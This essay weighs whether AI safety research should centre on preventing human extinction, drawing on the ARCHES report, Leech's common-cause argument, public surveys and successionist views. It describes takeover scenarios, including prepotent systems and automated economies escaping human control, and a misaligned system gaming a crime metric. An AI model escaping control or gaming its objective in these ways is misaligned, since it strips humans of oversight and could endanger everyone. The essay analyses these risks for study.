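# Should AI Safety Research Unite Around Preventing Human Extinction?

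## What would it mean to unite AI safety research around preventing extinction?

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers disagree about ethics and politics, about how likely the worst outcomes are, and about which harms deserve attention first. Some of them propose to work together anyway on a minimal shared objective, a goal so limited that nearly everyone already accepts it. The usual candidate is that AI should not cause human extinction. A libertarian and a socialist can both want this for their own reasons and put off the argument about what a good society looks like.

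The proposal sounds simpler than it is, partly because several neighbouring ideas go by similar names.

### The terms

Human extinction is the end of the human species. It would happen, for example, if machines altered the atmosphere so that nobody could breathe it and everyone died. A war that killed nine people in ten would be horrible, but it would not be extinction as long as the survivors carried on.

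Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for outcomes that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, counts extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be such a dystopia, because people would survive but lose the good future they might have had. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, writes that analysts of existential risk worry about these non-extinction cases at least as much as about extinction.

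Disempowerment is the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future, whether or not people survive. In February 2026, the machine learning researcher David Krueger gave a Canadian parliamentary committee the example of political power passing to AI systems that make decisions too fast for people to take any real part in them.

Alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with the values or intentions of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Suppose a city wants less crime and trains a system to reduce the number of reported crimes. If the system does this by discouraging victims from coming forward, it is misaligned. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes a future in which systems with slightly wrong targets like this one gradually take over policing, companies and logistics. Misalignment can therefore lead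 to disempowerment, in which humans lose most of their control but may never go extinct.

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. For a longtermist, the loss from extinction includes both the billions of people now alive and everyone who would have lived over the next million years. Many critics associate worry about extinction with longtermism, but people can object to everyone dying without being longtermists, which is a large part of the narrow goal's appeal.

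### Two research communities and a disputed border

AI ethics is research on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI, mostly of systems already in use. A typical question is whether software discriminates by race when it predicts which defendants will reoffend. People often describe AI safety as a separate camp concerned with future catastrophes, and the two have quarrelled for years over attention and money.

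The boundary between them is unclear. Andrew Critch, a mathematician then working on AI at UC Berkeley, explained part of the reason in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). Around 2015 and 2016 it became respectable to talk about "AI safety", and people who feared extinction began to use the phrase as a euphemism for that concern. As a result, Critch said, some people would declare that the navigation of self-driving cars "is not really AI safety". This is baffling to people outside that group, since keeping a car from crashing is plainly a matter of safety.

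*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers on AI safety, selected by searching two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, following citations from eleven influential papers, and screening the results. The largest of its eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when its input is slightly corrupted. Papers directly about existential risk made up only part of the smallest group. The review is good evidence that a lot of safety research has nothing to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence about proportions, because the search terms included any word beginning with "robust", which favours work on noisy data, and because the review left out the online forums where much of the discussion of extinction takes place, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge.

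According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the label matters because a field's boundaries help decide whom the public treats as an expert and whom politicians invite to speak.

### Three different things to unite around

"Uniting around extinction" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one of them is not automatically an argument for the others.

Uniting AI safety research around preventing extinction can mean defining a research field by that goal. The nearest real example is the *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. It covers research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and technical work that could make that risk extremely low. Preventing collisions between autonomous vehicles does not automatically qualify, and neither does removing racial discrimination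 from predictions of reoffending, but either can qualify as part of a coherent plan to extend the methods to existential risk. The definition is fairly modest because it describes a specialty called "AI existential safety" and does not redefine the rest of AI safety. It also covers more than extinction, which it gives as one example of an existential catastrophe. Defining AI safety itself as the prevention of extinction would be a much bigger step, because it would exclude people who work on preventing car crashes from the field.

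Uniting can also mean making a public demand as a coalition. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger says he initiated it. When Roose (2023) reported on the statement in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, including the heads of the leading AI companies. The signatories also include the climate writer Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to a summary in HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. The statement does not estimate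 the probability of extinction or propose any policy.

Coalitions do not always focus on extinction, though. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is backed by trade unions and religious bodies as well as AI safety groups, is about keeping humans in charge of AI. Even when a headline mentions extinction, the underlying worry may be different. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Loss of control might lead to extinction, but a person could fear it without expecting everyone to die.

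Finally, it can mean a standard that an AI system must meet. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) count an AI system too powerful for humanity to stop as misaligned, rather than just not very well aligned, if its deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot live. By that standard, a system that kept everyone alive under a permanent dictatorship would not be misaligned. Critch and Krueger note that other contexts might call for a different threshold.

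Some people accept one of these and reject another. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for example, signed the 2023 statement. Two years later, she and Gyevnar argued against treating AI safety as mainly the study of existential risk, while insisting that existential risk remains an important subject. These positions are consistent, because someone can want governments to take extinction seriously and still think it a poor definition of a field whose members mostly work on other things.

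Critch is a second case. He helped write the survival standard into ARCHES, but in *Some AI research areas*, an overview published later in 2020, he warns against declaring that "AI safety" should always mean existential safety. He uses "AI safety" to cover everything from self-driving cars to superintelligences, and treats existential safety as an extreme special case.

Conversely, a researcher might spend a career on extinction risk because so few others do, but decline to sign the statement because the risk seems too improbable to rank with nuclear war.

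### What ARCHES argued, and what it did not

ARCHES made an early, explicit case for focusing on extinction when the subject was still awkward. Krueger told the Canadian committee that it had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. When he and Critch wrote ARCHES, they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. To show how far authors had avoided the subject, Critch suggests in the Future of Life Institute interview reading *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known agenda from 2016, while pretending to find existential risk ridiculous. The paper still makes sense as a discussion of robots that knock over vases. Critch didn't mean this as a complaint, since it made the agenda agreeable to people who did not care about extinction, but he wanted a document that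 kept extinction in view throughout.

The report examines how each of twenty-nine areas of existing research could help humanity survive, and what harm it might do. Critch did not want to divide readers by how likely they thought extinction was, so the report is meant to be usable whether they put the chance at 1% or 30%.

Why extinction, and not global catastrophes in general? Critch and Krueger give two reasons: "relative concreteness, and agreeability."

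The first is about precision. Critch says in the interview that computer scientists tend to be allergic to anything vague, and whether humans exist is a question concrete enough for them to work with. Some cases are still unclear, such as whether humanity is extinct if digital copies of human minds outlast the last biological human, or if humanity lets itself die out when it could have prevented it. Critch and Krueger set aside the question about digital minds because they suspect the answer would make little difference to most present-day approaches. For the other case, they advise careful readers to take "human extinction" in places as short for "involuntary human extinction".

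Agreeability is the more interesting reason. Critch and Krueger compare survival with a more ambitious aim, AI that provably benefits all of humanity. Researchers pursuing that aim would first have to define what benefits humanity, which is hard because people's preferences are ill-defined, changeable and often in conflict. It should be easier to agree on which scenarios count as extinction, or at least on avoiding all of them.

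The same reasoning applies to other disasters. In the interview, Critch remarks that people argue much less about what extinction is than about what would be as bad. Some people would rank a permanent totalitarian regime or a vast number of suffering AI systems below extinction, and others would rank them above it. Critch did not want the people working to prevent these disasters to split over the ranking, which is partly why he kept "existential" for extinction and used "societal-scale risk" for the rest.

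All of this justifies the scope of one report, *ARCHES* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). Critch and Krueger say their primary goal is not to argue that an AI catastrophe is likely, or that existential safety is "an overriding ethical priority". They leave out many other safety and social problems to keep the report focused, and say the omission is no judgement of those problems' importance. They also don't propose that AI safety as a whole should confine itself to extinction. Their aim, according to the report's web page, is for discussion in both AI safety and AI ethics to "include" existential safety. In the interview, Critch goes further and warns people who fear extinction not to get angry at colleagues who study, say, unfair lending by algorithms. He thinks both groups face the same habit in computer science of talking only about benefits.

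Critch widened the definition later that year. In the overview, Critch defines AI existential safety as preventing risks whose moral significance is comparable to extinction or greater, and Burden et al. adopt this version. Whether it covers a permanent dictatorship depends on whether one thinks that would be about as bad as extinction, which is the kind of argument the narrow definition avoided.

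The forum post *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* makes a stronger claim about what the whole movement should do. It argues that AI safety should engage in only as much politics as its central aims require. Its examples of those aims are that humanity doesn't die and that humanity is not fully disempowered, so even this argument for a narrow focus covers more than extinction.

One of the two main questions in the dispute is whether people really share the goal of human survival. ARCHES assumes they do without offering a survey, and for most people the assumption is surely right. But when Critch described how computer scientists reacted to the topic, one response he had heard was that machines will of course replace humanity, that building them is the field's job, and that they will be better than us. This was a rough impression from conversations, so it is weak evidence of how common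 the view is, but it does show that some people who build AI don't share the goal.

Whether a shared goal is worth what it leaves out depends a good deal on the kind of unity. Someone who signs a statement about extinction can still campaign against biased software. But if the field is defined around preventing extinction, researchers whose work falls outside that definition may find it harder to get grants.

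## Why might people with different values all want to prevent extinction?

ARCHES assumed that nearly everyone wants humanity to survive. Gavin Leech's *Existential risk as common cause* (2018) explains why people who disagree about almost everything else might agree on this. Leech wrote it for a forum on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

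Leech starts with someone who thinks art is the only thing that makes life worth living. This person might go into finance to fund artists, or campaign for government support for the arts. But nobody can enjoy art if everybody is dead, so the art lover also has a reason to care about how the world might end. The argument has three steps:

1. Experiencing art is good in itself.
2. The extinction of life would destroy all such experience and prevent any more of it.
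3. So it is good to reduce the risk of extinction, if only to keep art possible.

The same steps work for other values. Leech borrows a list of more than a hundred from Caspar Oesterheld, including democracy, obedience, wealth, collective property, monogamy and fun. But the second step is about the end of all life, and a few things on the list would survive the end of humanity alone. Someone who values nature above everything else might expect it to do better without us.

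Leech admits it is unsurprising that so many viewpoints count the end of the world as bad. That agreement is enough for some purposes. Countries could sign a treaty against building machines that would kill everyone as long as each of them thinks extinction is bad, even if some think other things are worse. But anyone who wants other people to give up their current work and prevent extinction instead has to show more than that extinction is bad.

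### From good to most important

According to Leech, preventing extinction would be most important if extinction is fairly likely fairly soon and people can do something about it. Leech finds it implausible that one lifetime of direct work for a value could outweigh every future instance of that value. This claim applies only to consequentialists (people who judge actions by their results) who give reasonable weight to future lives.

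For the art lover, the value of lowering extinction risk depends on how much art the future would hold if humanity survives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the art lover can either add 0.01 units of art directly or lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. If the future would hold 1,000 units, lowering the risk adds 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 units on average, so adding art directly is better. If it would hold a million units, lowering the risk adds 1 unit on average, a hundred times as much as adding art directly. The two options are equally good if the future would hold 10,000 units.

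The answer depends just as much on the size of the reduction. If a career lowers the risk by only one in a billion, direct work again does more good, even with a million units at stake (0.01 against 0.001). Leech concedes that nobody really knows how tractable these risks are, since humanity has no experience of century-long projects with one chance of success.

Leech originally made an exception for people who are confident that extinction won't happen, but dropped it because of an argument from Ord, who points out that if extinction is very unlikely, humanity probably has a long future to protect. If the risk is 1% a year forever, humanity can expect to last about another hundred years. At 0.01% a year, it can expect about ten thousand, so averting a one-in-a-million chance of extinction saves a hundred times as many expected years. But a safer world also has less risk to avert. If a career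 removes a fixed share of one year's risk, the two effects cancel out, and the work is worth about the same in either world. Ord's argument is a good reply to people who think a low risk makes the work pointless, but it doesn't show that the work should come first.

The arithmetic also assumes that a million units of art are a thousand times as good as a thousand units. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of several effective altruist organisations, questions this kind of assumption in an online debate, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). He imagines a large, peaceful and very happy society that never leaves the solar system and ends with the sun in five billion years. He then asks whether it would be right to swap this society for a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a society twenty times the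 size. By simple multiplication the gamble is worth twice as much, since 10% of 20 is 2, but MacAskill finds it hard to accept that the swap would be right. If value levels off as the future grows, the million-unit case is weaker. MacAskill still thinks that far more is at stake in the future than in the present century.

### The case from people alive today

Extinction in the next few decades would kill billions of people who are alive now and want to keep living. The case for preventing it therefore doesn't need calculations about the next five billion years, which will put off a lot of people. Critch thinks most people can understand and support AI existential safety without being longtermists or effective altruists, and he has given this as the main reason ARCHES is explicitly about existential safety.

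MacAskill puts a rough price on how much people want to live. The US government estimates what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death and expresses the result as the value of a statistical life, which is around $10 million. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to eliminate a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. This doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

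MacAskill then considers a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the United States. At the government's rate, cutting one person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000. Doing so for the country's more than 300 million people is therefore worth more than $3 trillion. MacAskill gives a cautious figure of "over $1 trillion".

Two participants in the debate objected. Christopher Clay doubted that the official figure reflects public feeling, because governments spend much more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Tremlett called it a tool for choosing between investments and pointed out that the government would spend far more than $10 million per person to rescue a few hostages. Officials designed the number for much smaller trade-offs, so Tremlett thought it was no guide to the value of avoiding extinction.

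These objections weaken the exact figure more than the point behind it. Under MacAskill's calculation, a family of four would owe $40,000, which many families don't have. But even a hundredth of the total would be more than $30 billion, and people don't have to care about the distant future to want to pay that much.

However, MacAskill used the calculation to argue for working on improving the future that survivors would have. Because so many people want to avoid being killed, he expects them to put more money and effort into preventing catastrophes as the evidence of danger grows. Improving the survivors' future is likely to remain far more neglected, so an extra person might do more good there. If that's right, preventing extinction is a good goal for a coalition because so many people want it, but for the same reason it is a weaker choice for someone looking for neglected work.

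People who care only about those alive today have other ways to save lives besides preventing extinction. In the comments on Leech's post, one reader cites a model by Gregory Lewis in which reducing existential risk costs about $100,000 per present life saved, compared with $3,500 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets. Another reader cites an estimate of $3 to $1,000 per present life saved for work on AI. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. That reduction would cost about $800 million under the first model and between $24,000 and $8 million under the second estimate. It would have to cost less than $28 million to save lives at a lower cost than mosquito nets do. The estimates are too far apart to show which cause should come first.

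### Who can reject the argument

Leech lists many kinds of people who can ignore the argument, including nihilists, who think there are no moral facts, and people who put their duties to those close to them above the interests of any number of strangers. The list also includes egoists, although most of them would presumably still want to prevent extinction because it would kill them too.

A much larger group may be people who honour their values without promoting them, a distinction that Leech takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Someone who promotes honesty tries to make the world more honest, whereas someone who honours it doesn't lie. Kantians, Aristotelians and followers of some religions tend to honour their values. Being honest doesn't require them to prevent extinction, though another duty, such as caring for others, might. One commenter suspected that many or even most objections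 to focusing on existential risk come from people who honour their values rather than promote them.

This exception is less of a problem for a shared goal about AI than for Leech's general argument. Nearly every duty-based ethical theory forbids killing innocent people, and building a machine that will probably kill everyone looks like a clear violation. A Kantian engineer can therefore refuse to build it without estimating how much good the future holds, though Kantian ethics doesn't obviously require a violinist to give up music for AI safety research.

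Some people reject the idea that continued life is good. An absolute negative utilitarian thinks that only reducing suffering matters, so a painless end to all life could look like an improvement. Others who focus on suffering may think only that some futures would be worse than extinction. Antinatalists think it is bad to bring people into existence. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement of 1991 as an example of a group that has openly called for extinction. But people can believe that nobody should have children and still be horrified at the thought of a machine killing the children who already exist. Many antinatalists could therefore join a campaign against extinction by AI, even though they would welcome a gradual and voluntary end to the species.

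Some deep ecologists, who value nature for its own sake, might also prefer a world without humans. Leech replies that they would need a catastrophe that kills every human but spares the rest of life, and that disasters caused by advanced technology might not be so selective. A commenter adds that the brightening sun will make the Earth too hot for most animals and plants in 500 million to a billion years, and that only a technological species could delay this. Leech doubts that the commenter's argument would persuade many deep ecologists, who may care more about leaving nature alone than about making it last.

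### The mirror-image argument

A commenter on Leech's post reversed the argument by pointing out that if extinction ends everything good, it also ends everything bad. By the same three steps, someone whose main concern is cruelty has a reason to want extinction, because it would stop all cruelty and prevent any more of it. Oesterheld's list includes several things that most people would call bad, such as pain and racism.

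Leech replied that almost everyone wants more of something, and asked how many people primarily value removing some evil. The commenter answered that people may agree about evils like suffering and injustice even more than they agree about goods, so the answer depends on how the goods weigh against the evils. The exchange ended with the suggestion that most people aren't antinatalists, so they presumably expect the good to outweigh the bad, unless they haven't thought about it.

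The objection shows that Leech's argument isn't independent of values, because it needs the extra premise that a continued future would contain more good than bad. Most people probably accept that premise, but they could change their minds if they came to expect a terrible future.

A better reply is that someone who hates cruelty can hardly approve of killing the eight billion people alive today against their will, whatever that would prevent later. This reply doesn't apply if humanity dies out because everyone freely decides not to have children, but people who worry about AI rarely worry about that.

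### People who would welcome AI successors

One could also reject the argument by denying that human extinction would end everything that matters. If AI systems could be conscious, create art and lead better lives than ours, the good things might continue without us. Journalists have started to call people who want this outcome AI successionists.

The best-known defender of succession is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2025. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-part argument that succession to AI or augmented humans is inevitable. He said that no government or organisation represents a unified human view on how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

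Sutton thinks people should feel positive about this future, though someone could accept his whole prediction and dread it. He counts the arrival of designed beings as the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life, and thinks we can choose whether to see AI systems as our offspring or as strangers. In a talk abstract, *The future of AI*, he wrote that people should embrace the change "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

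Sutton can believe this without wanting anyone to die, and he told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed. He went further in an interview for a Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes. The interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", and that if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". That condition is demanding, but someone who holds this view doesn't share the goal of human survival in all circumstances.

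Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises events about what he calls a worthy successor. In a Wired report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, he describes this as an intelligence so capable and wise that people would be glad to let it, rather than humanity, decide "the future path of life itself". He is calling for humans to hand over control, which they might survive. Some of his guests go further. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he held in New York, where a researcher from a major AI company said it was okay if humans didn't survive, because AI systems had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

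It is unclear how many people hold this view. Vox reports that the symposium drew people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and concludes that the view isn't fringe. But attendees don't necessarily share it, and one speaker, a former member of Congress, wants AI to remain a tool. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, says in the Wall Street Journal essay that he often hears such ideas when AI researchers get together. He thinks there are few real believers, but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". These accounts don't establish how common the view is, but they fit the reaction that Critch had heard from computer scientists.

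The label "AI successionism" also hides a disagreement about what counts as extinction. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that journalists who use the label miss a larger group in Silicon Valley. These people reject replacement by AI but want to replace our biological species with transformed versions of themselves, for example by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres, a fierce critic of both groups, considers them both pro-extinctionist, but someone who plans to upload their mind would probably say they are trying to survive.

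Statements on the subject are often ambiguous. In October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us, but the post doesn't say what would happen to humans.

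The wording of the shared goal therefore matters a great deal. Tremlett's debate was about the extinction of "earth-originating intelligent life". One participant put the chance of that well below 1% this century, partly because an AI that killed every human would itself count as surviving intelligent life. Tremlett replied that a world with no people and only unconscious machines was meant to count as extinction. A successionist could support preserving intelligent life in this sense while opposing a pledge to preserve humans.

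### How bad ordinary people think extinction would be

In the first survey reported in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78% of 183 Americans said that human extinction would be bad. Respondents also felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it, with an average rating of 6.0 on a seven-point scale.

The main experiment used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or between the last two. Parfit thought it was greater between the last two, because only extinction destroys the whole future. Schubert and colleagues say people who agree with him find extinction "uniquely bad".

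Few members of the public found extinction uniquely bad. To find out why, the researchers gave other participants altered versions of the question. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad in samples of 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
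| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and any survivors eventually build a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The researchers conclude that people normally focus on the immediate deaths, which are almost as numerous when 80% of people die as when everyone does. More people notice what is special about the end of a species when the victims are zebras, or when people are sterilized rather than killed, though sterilization made no statistically significant difference in the American sample. Describing a wonderful future had the largest effect. By contrast, among 28 people who considered existential risk the most important cause and ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

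So the public and the specialists both want to prevent extinction, but often for different reasons. This is what we would expect from Leech's argument, and it makes a coalition possible. It also means that most of the public would see a disaster that kills 80% of humanity as nearly as urgent as extinction, but a strict focus on extinction would leave such disasters out.

More recent surveys found less agreement that extinction is bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) included "neither good nor bad" as an answer. Across two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% called extinction within a century bad, 7% to 9% called it good, and the remaining fifth to a quarter chose neither. That is a clear majority, but not "nearly everyone". The extra option may explain why fewer people called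 extinction bad than the 78% in the earlier study. The surveys also asked only about extinction in general, and people who are indifferent to that may feel differently about a company building a machine that causes it.

People who think extinction is bad don't necessarily make preventing it their top priority. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when 251 other Americans ranked it against seven everyday issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. They disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about any other issue.

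People gave extinction a low ranking even though they thought it was possible. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. When the researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be to become the top priority, the median answers were 30% and 40%, respectively.

Coleman and colleagues tried to shift these judgements in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, some participants began by considering a risk to a city of a million people, to emphasise how much larger the stakes of extinction are. This lowered the median probability they required from 20% to 9.5%, but did not significantly change how they would divide resources between extinction and other problems.

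In the second experiment, some participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, which is essentially the calculation in the art example. Most of them could apply it correctly in practice problems, but the lesson didn't make them give extinction a higher priority. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among people who hadn't taken the lesson.

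## Does aiming only at survival make the technical problem clearer or easier?

Almost everyone can want humanity to survive, but an engineer can't work out what to build from that goal alone. In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger try to turn it into a technical standard by defining how powerful an AI system would have to be to put everyone at risk, and what it would have to do with that power to count as misaligned.

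### Power that nobody can take back

Critch and Krueger call a system prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone alive agreed to try. Redirecting the change doesn't count as stopping it.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch imagines an AI salesman that goes door to door and covers the world's roofs with cheap solar panels. Countries would depend less on each other for energy, and world politics would change. However, people could stop the salesman by agreeing not to answer the door, so it is transformative but not prepotent.

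A system could become prepotent without being smarter than people at everything. Robot factories that did their own research and built more factories might expand until we couldn't stop them. Something that copied itself fast enough might overwhelm us, as a virus can kill a more intelligent host. A system with great social skill might talk governments into giving up their resources, or break up every attempt to unite against it. For this reason, Critch and Krueger avoid starting from "superintelligence", Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch doesn't want researchers to wait for a superintelligence before they start worrying.

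ARCHES calls a prepotent system, one that causes change people can't stop, misaligned if humanity can't survive its deployment. Once a system meets that standard, nobody can prevent extinction, though everyone may still be alive and the end may be decades away. If humanity can survive a prepotent system, people may still be able to steer the change it causes. A system could also become prepotent or misaligned long after its launch, so checking it on launch day isn't enough.

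Critch has said he dislikes that this definition makes extinction the threshold for "misaligned", because that is a value judgement which suggests anything short of extinction is acceptable. He would have preferred "unsurvivable", but some early readers wanted the familiar term. "Unsurvivable" seems better, because an engineer can ask whether people would survive a system without settling what else people should want from it.

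Another odd consequence of the definition is that alignment depends on the world as well as on the system. Critch and Krueger describe a case in which people fight a war after a system is deployed and destroy the resources they needed to withstand its effects. The system behaves exactly as before, but it is now misaligned because people have become weaker, and inspecting the program alone could not have revealed this.

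### The human fragility argument

To explain why a prepotent system would kill everyone, Critch and Krueger start from the fact that people can live only in a narrow range of conditions. We need oxygen, liquid water, complicated food, and tolerable levels of heat and radiation. Machines don't, and engineers can already build them to work on Mars and under the ocean. Critch and Krueger don't assume that the system would hate people, or even that it would have goals.

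Critch and Krueger add that a prepotent system changes the whole Earth in ways that people can't stop. This is true by definition, so it isn't evidence about whether anyone will ever build such a system. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay on technical ways to prevent large-scale harm, claims that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. This is compatible with the fragility argument if people could stop the superintelligence, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, because it then wouldn't be prepotent. Someone could therefore accept everything Critch and Krueger say about prepotent systems and still expect that nobody will ever build one.

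The argument depends most on the premise that large changes to the Earth, if they continue long enough, will usually ruin at least one of the conditions people need to survive. No single cause of extinction has to be likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people need 50 conditions and a system has an independent 2% chance of ruining each one. The chance that all 50 hold is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of extinction is about 64%. If the chance of ruining each condition is only 0.1%, the chance of extinction falls to about 5%.

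But the chances might be far from independent. A system that aimed to keep people alive would protect the air, water and food together. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be deadly to us. Unlike planets, though, AI systems are designed by people, most of whom want to survive, so they aren't a random sample of all possible systems.

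Critch and Krueger accept this. They conclude only that a prepotent system would probably be unsurvivable if nobody made any effort to make it safe. They don't say how much effort would be enough, and the research on accidents that they cite is mixed. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that complex systems with tightly connected parts will fail catastrophically by default. Studies of highly reliable organisations suggest that people can run hazardous systems for decades without incident, but a machine that nobody can ever switch off would have to stay safe for much longer.

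In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch concludes that nobody should build prepotent AI, even one meant to look after us. While people control conditions on Earth, they can correct their mistakes, as they still could with climate change. He thinks almost any prepotent system we could make would be unsurvivable and that colleagues who find the problem easier are confused, though he adds that he may be the confused one.

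The fragility argument gives researchers a definite problem to work on, even though it doesn't show that extinction is likely. The problem is how to recognise, before anyone deploys a system, that it is or could become prepotent.

### One owner or many

The case for aiming at survival rather than "benefit to humanity" gets stronger as more people become involved. If one person owns one AI system, "do what the owner wants" is at least a fairly clear instruction. Critch asks what alignment would mean if many people owned many systems, and some of them were getting rich very fast while others were getting poor. The systems would be aligned for some of them. He thinks people should debate what alignment would mean in this case, but they can ask whether AI caused human extinction without having that debate first.

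Ensuring survival is also a smaller technical problem than ensuring that AI benefits everyone. Critch and Krueger point out that a system that provably benefited all of humanity would, on most definitions of benefit, preserve our ability to avoid extinction. The reverse isn't true, since a system could leave us alive but miserable. Critch also distrusts the larger aim, arguing in Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch on How AI Learns from Culture (and Why It Matters)* that looking for the "best" values for AI is a philosophical trap.

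ARCHES treats the relationship between people and AI as delegation, in which people hand over responsibility for a task. Delegation can involve one or more parties on each side. An institution counts as one party if it is united enough to act like a single person.

| Who delegates | To one AI system | To several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One person or institution | Someone asks an assistant to answer their email | A company runs a fleet of delivery robots |
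| Several people or institutions | A committee shares control of one powerful system | Competing firms and governments each use their own systems |

According to Critch and Krueger, an arrangement with one owner and one powerful system won't last long. Outsiders will want a share of the control, the creators may disagree about what to do with the system, the company will want to sell copies, and rivals will try to build their own.

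Even if every AI system obeyed its owner perfectly, humanity could still die out, because each owner may gain from deploying a system whose harm falls mostly on others, as with air pollution. Imagine 100 companies, each of which gains 10 units by deploying a system that does 20 units of damage, spread evenly over all 100. Each company bears only 0.2 units of the damage its own system does, so it comes out 9.8 ahead by deploying, whatever the others do. But if all 100 deploy, each gains 10 and suffers 20, leaving it 10 units worse off than if none had deployed. If the damage is to something people need to stay alive, enough of it could kill everyone.

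Critch and Krueger describe how this might happen to a whole economy. Idealistic people, hoping to make industries such as finance more efficient, set up fully automated companies. These outcompete the companies that people run. Other automated companies move into mining and forestry and supply raw materials, until the automated companies can keep growing by trading only with one another. People then have nothing to offer them and no way to bargain. The economy has become prepotent although nobody intended it, and its waste or use of resources could make the Earth unsurvivable.

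Obedience alone can't explain this outcome, though. If people still owned these companies and could give them new orders, they could tell the companies to stop poisoning the air. For everyone to die, the owners must have lost control, or any owner who gives that order alone must lose out to competitors. Governments have sometimes solved problems of this kind. Scientists discovered in 1973 that gases called CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, and countries signed a treaty to ban them in 1987. Fourteen years was a fast response to a gas, but it would be a very slow response to software. Critch and Krueger mention the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs belonging to competing owners together caused a sudden collapse.

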